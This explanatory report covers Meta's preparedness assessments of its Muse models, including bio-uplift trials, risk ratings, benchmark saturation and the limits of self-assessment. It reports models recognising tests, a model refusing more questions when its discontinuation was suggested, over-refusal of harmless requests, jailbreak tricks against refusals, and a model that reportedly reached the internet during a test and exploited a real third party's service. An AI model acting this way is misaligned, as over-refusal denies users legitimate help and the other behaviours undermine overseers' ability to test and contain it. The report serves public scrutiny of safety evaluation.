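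The models may still have helped. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish, and with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial benefit, but makes a fourfold increase unlikely.

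The obvious explanation for the gap between the two studies is that models can't supply hands-on skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, similarly suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

But bad advice was also part of the problem. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the trial's records with colleagues from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They looked at the DNA assembly task, which begins with choosing the right materials and method, a step people can do entirely on a computer.

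The original analysis had counted 56 people with models as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. But the laboratory notebooks showed that many people had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore have been as high as 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count.

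Rodriguez and colleagues can't tell how the other participants would have done with better advice, but they found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. The trial is therefore a poor guide to current models, and a repeat could well show more uplift.

Basic laboratory skill may also be a weaker barrier than people assume. Jia and colleagues argue that novices can learn techniques such as pipetting and sterile work within weeks, but need years to develop the judgement to solve unfamiliar problems. The trial gives this some support, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. But the low completion rate shows that carrying out a whole series of procedures is much harder.

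A participant who completed every task would still have been far from making a weapon. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and the materials, simplified some steps, and didn't ask participants to combine the tasks into one continuous process. An attacker would have to set up a laboratory, get the materials, and carry out the full process without attracting attention.

Automation could remove some of the remaining need for manual skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes BioMARS, a system in which AI models direct a two-armed robot. The system has grown cells about as successfully as people working by hand. If attackers had access to such machines, high scores on computer tasks would be a more direct warning of real-world danger.

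## What does Li do at Meta?

Li helps assess whether Meta's AI models are safe to release. The evidence is that the June 2026 report on Muse Spark Contemplating and the July report on Muse Spark 1.1 both name Li as a contact.

Meta credits both reports to two teams, one for preparedness, red teaming and alignment (making models behave as intended) and one for AI security. Neither report gives Li's job title or identifies who ran which test. The July report is more than 110 pages long and covers topics from biological weapons to the model's personality, so many people must have worked on it. Li is its only contact, which suggests a central role, but we can't credit Li with particular findings or with the decision to release the model.

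Li has published very little about the job, and it's unclear whether Li has worked on Muse Wonder, Meta's newer and more capable model.

### How Meta decides whether it can release a model

Both reports present preparedness assessments, in which a developer tests a model before release to see whether it could contribute to a catastrophe. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets out the procedure and covers three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, meaning that people permanently lose the ability to direct or shut down a powerful AI system.

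In each area, Meta starts with the outcomes it wants to prevent. Each must be plausible, catastrophic, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be "net new", meaning nobody could cause it today at the same scale or cost without general-purpose AI. These criteria focus on the harm that AI adds, but they leave slower harms to other parts of the company.

Meta then writes threat scenarios, which describe how a model could help bring about each outcome. In one, a small group with low or moderate skill becomes able to carry out complex chemical or biological procedures. The model abilities that would help include knowing science at a graduate level and explaining technical material to non-experts.

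Next, Meta tests the model without safeguards and assigns one of three risk levels:

| Level | Meaning | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Further development could itself contribute substantially to a threat scenario, or release would make one possible that otherwise wouldn't be, and safeguards can't prevent this | Restricts access to the model and continues development only if it can bring the risk to an acceptable level |
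| High | Release could contribute substantially to a threat scenario | Releases the model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Moderate or lower | The model has relevant abilities but couldn't contribute substantially | Can release the model |

Finally, Meta judges the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. It can therefore rate a model high risk and still release it.

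The meaning of "substantially" matters a lot because Meta defines its weapons thresholds by uplift, or how much a model helps someone. No benchmark score can establish that a model has crossed one. The chemistry and biology results in the July report all come from testing the model by itself, so evaluators have to judge how much a high-scoring model would help a real person. The studies of novices found very different amounts of uplift for computer tasks and laboratory work.

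### What Meta found in Muse Spark 1.1

Meta reached these ratings for Muse Spark 1.1:

| Area | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | High | Moderate or lower |
| Cybersecurity | High not ruled out | Moderate or lower |
| Loss of control | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

Meta measured the model's dangerous abilities using a "helpful-only" version, which it hadn't trained to refuse requests, because refusals could hide what the model can do.

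The cybersecurity rating was new, since Meta had still considered this risk moderate or lower in June. Muse Spark 1.1 then solved 92.9% of the hacking puzzles in the Cybench benchmark on a single attempt, up from 65.4% for the first Muse Spark model. Meta was also about to let outside developers connect the model to their own tools, which would make these skills easier to use.

On harder tasks, though, the model was far behind its rivals. On ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Muse Spark 1.1 completed 5 of 869 tasks within a two-hour limit, while OpenAI reported 216 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta was therefore quite cautious in treating the model as high risk in cybersecurity.

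The loss-of-control rating is harder to check, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that a near-final version of the first Muse Spark model recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. On a Google DeepMind test of situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances), the first Muse Spark model scored 29.3 and Muse Spark 1.1 scored 55.1.

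Meta also checked Muse Spark Contemplating for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The model refused many more questions when the evaluators suggested that Meta might discontinue it, but its accuracy on the ones it answered hardly changed. In its written reasoning, it cited safety as the reason for refusing. This is mildly reassuring, although a model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of why it acted.

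#### How the safeguards work

Meta's main safeguards against chemical and biological misuse are refusals, monitoring of users' behaviour over time, and measures to deter people who keep trying. With its safeguards on, Muse Spark 1.1 refused 97.7% of the prompts in BioTIER, a biosecurity test from SecureBio. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94.9%, GPT-5.5 69.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 57.7%.

The rate for Muse Spark 1.1 fell only to 96.8% when Meta added common tricks for getting past refusals. But Meta applied these tricks in the same way to every prompt, and Li's 2024 study at Scale suggests that the figure may therefore overstate how well the refusals would hold up against someone patient. Monitoring is meant to help with such people, but Meta keeps the details of its safeguards private.

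Muse Spark 1.1 refuses so many requests that it also refuses some harmless ones. In one cybersecurity test, it wrongly refused 5.7% of them, down from 11.0% for the first Muse Spark model. The rate was 1.3% for GPT-5.5 and 0.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) lists filtering of the training data among Meta's protections. Yet the helpful-only version of Muse Spark 1.1 answered 89% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. Meta's filter may remove narrower and more dangerous material, but it clearly leaves most of the knowledge that WMDP measures, unlike the filter O'Brien and colleagues tried on much smaller models. Meta seems to rely mainly on stopping the model from sharing this knowledge, whereas Li and colleagues designed RMU to remove it.

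### What can WMDP and VCT still tell evaluators?

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three Muse models and three rivals. The scores for Muse Spark Contemplating come from the June report and the rest from the July report.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | VCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 88.4 | 85.6 | 49.7 |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | 90.3 | 87.2 | 51.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 89.0 | 87.0 | 52.0 |
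| GPT-5.5 | 90.4 | 85.5 | 52.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5 | 86.3 | 44.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 86.8 | 82.0 | 41.6 |

All six models beat the available human scores by a wide margin. Meta cites an expert score of about 60% on WMDP, but that score covers only a subset of the questions, so the comparison is rough. On VCT, Muse Spark 1.1 scored more than twice as high as the virologists did.

Comparing the models with each other is much less informative. On WMDP biology, only 3.6 points separate the best from the worst. Small differences may also be noise. Meta's June report gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a VCT score of 46.9%, and its July report gives it 44.6%. If a model's score can change by over two points between reports, we can't learn anything from the 0.1-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark 1.1.

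Researchers call a benchmark saturated when leading models score so close to the top that it no longer separates them. The models may still differ a lot in what they can do. For example, GPT-5.5 beats Kimi K2.5 by less than four points on WMDP biology, but by 67.4 to 36.0 on BioDesign Tools, a set of complex tasks done with specialised biology software.

The contrast is just as clear in cybersecurity. In the June report, the first Muse Spark model and Claude Opus 4.6 did about equally well on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, scoring 89.8% and 90.1%, but on Cybench Muse Spark scored 65.4% and Claude scored 93.0%. Claude's Cybench score comes from Anthropic and leaves out three of the 40 puzzles, which is too few to explain the gap.

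Saturation also makes it hard to see progress from one model to the next. Between the first Muse Spark model and Muse Spark 1.1, the WMDP biology score rose by 0.6 points, while the BioDesign Tools score rose by 16.

A saturated test can still serve as a first check. Meta uses Cybench as a "gate", so a model that does well on it must go through harder and more realistic tests. Li and colleagues had suggested a similar use for WMDP. But a gate saves effort only if some models score below the threshold, and leading models now do so well on WMDP that evaluators could skip it and start with the harder tests. WMDP remains more useful for weaker models and for research on unlearning, where scores still vary widely.

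VCT leaves models more room to improve, but a higher score might not change much at Meta, which already rates Muse Spark 1.1 without safeguards as high risk in biology. Unless a model came close to the critical level, Meta's decision to release it would depend on how well the safeguards worked, which VCT doesn't measure.

### Should Meta assess its own models?

The best argument for self-assessment is that a developer can test a model before anyone else uses it, and can switch off the refusals to measure the model's knowledge. In its reports, Meta couldn't give chemistry and biology scores for Claude Opus 4.8 because the model refused too many of the questions. Outside testers would have the same difficulty with any well-protected model unless its developer gave them a version without safeguards.

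Publishing the results also allows some outside scrutiny. Meta says its reports will cover both the findings and the shortcomings of its tests. The July report includes unflattering results, such as the model's weak performance on hacking tasks compared with rivals and its increased situational awareness.

The argument against is that Meta has a strong commercial interest in the answer. Alexandr Wang runs the division that builds the Muse models. As Chief AI Officer, he also oversees the testing, assigns the risk level together with the Director of Alignment and Risk, and approves the release. Meta provides for useful checks, including reviews by an internal governance team, board oversight and whistleblower protection, but they are all inside the company.

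For the June report, Meta worked with the consultancies Deloitte, Faculty and Frontier Design, and with SecureBio, which helped develop VCT. These outside experts helped design tests and interpret the results, but Meta made the decision.

Outsiders also can't fully check that decision, because Meta doesn't publish its full set of safeguards or the detailed steps of its threat scenarios. That is reasonable, since both could help an attacker. But the case for release depends entirely on safeguards reducing a high risk to a moderate one, and that part of the assessment has the least public evidence. Readers can see how often the model refuses a list of prompts, but not how quickly Meta would notice someone who had found a way around the refusals.

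In August 2026, one of Meta's models reportedly gained internet access during a cybersecurity test with the outside company Irregular and exploited a weakness in a real third party's service, according to the AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* page. US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how Meta contains models during tests and who authorises weaker safeguards for them.

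Another weakness is that Meta can release a model before outsiders have seen the full case that it is safe, because the framework calls only for publication "in a timely manner". Muse Wonder became available on October 12, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026). Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, describes a model card with familiar ratings: Meta couldn't rule out high risk in chemistry and biology without safeguards, but judged the remaining risk moderate or lower. Meta said a full report with more safety evaluations would follow "soon".
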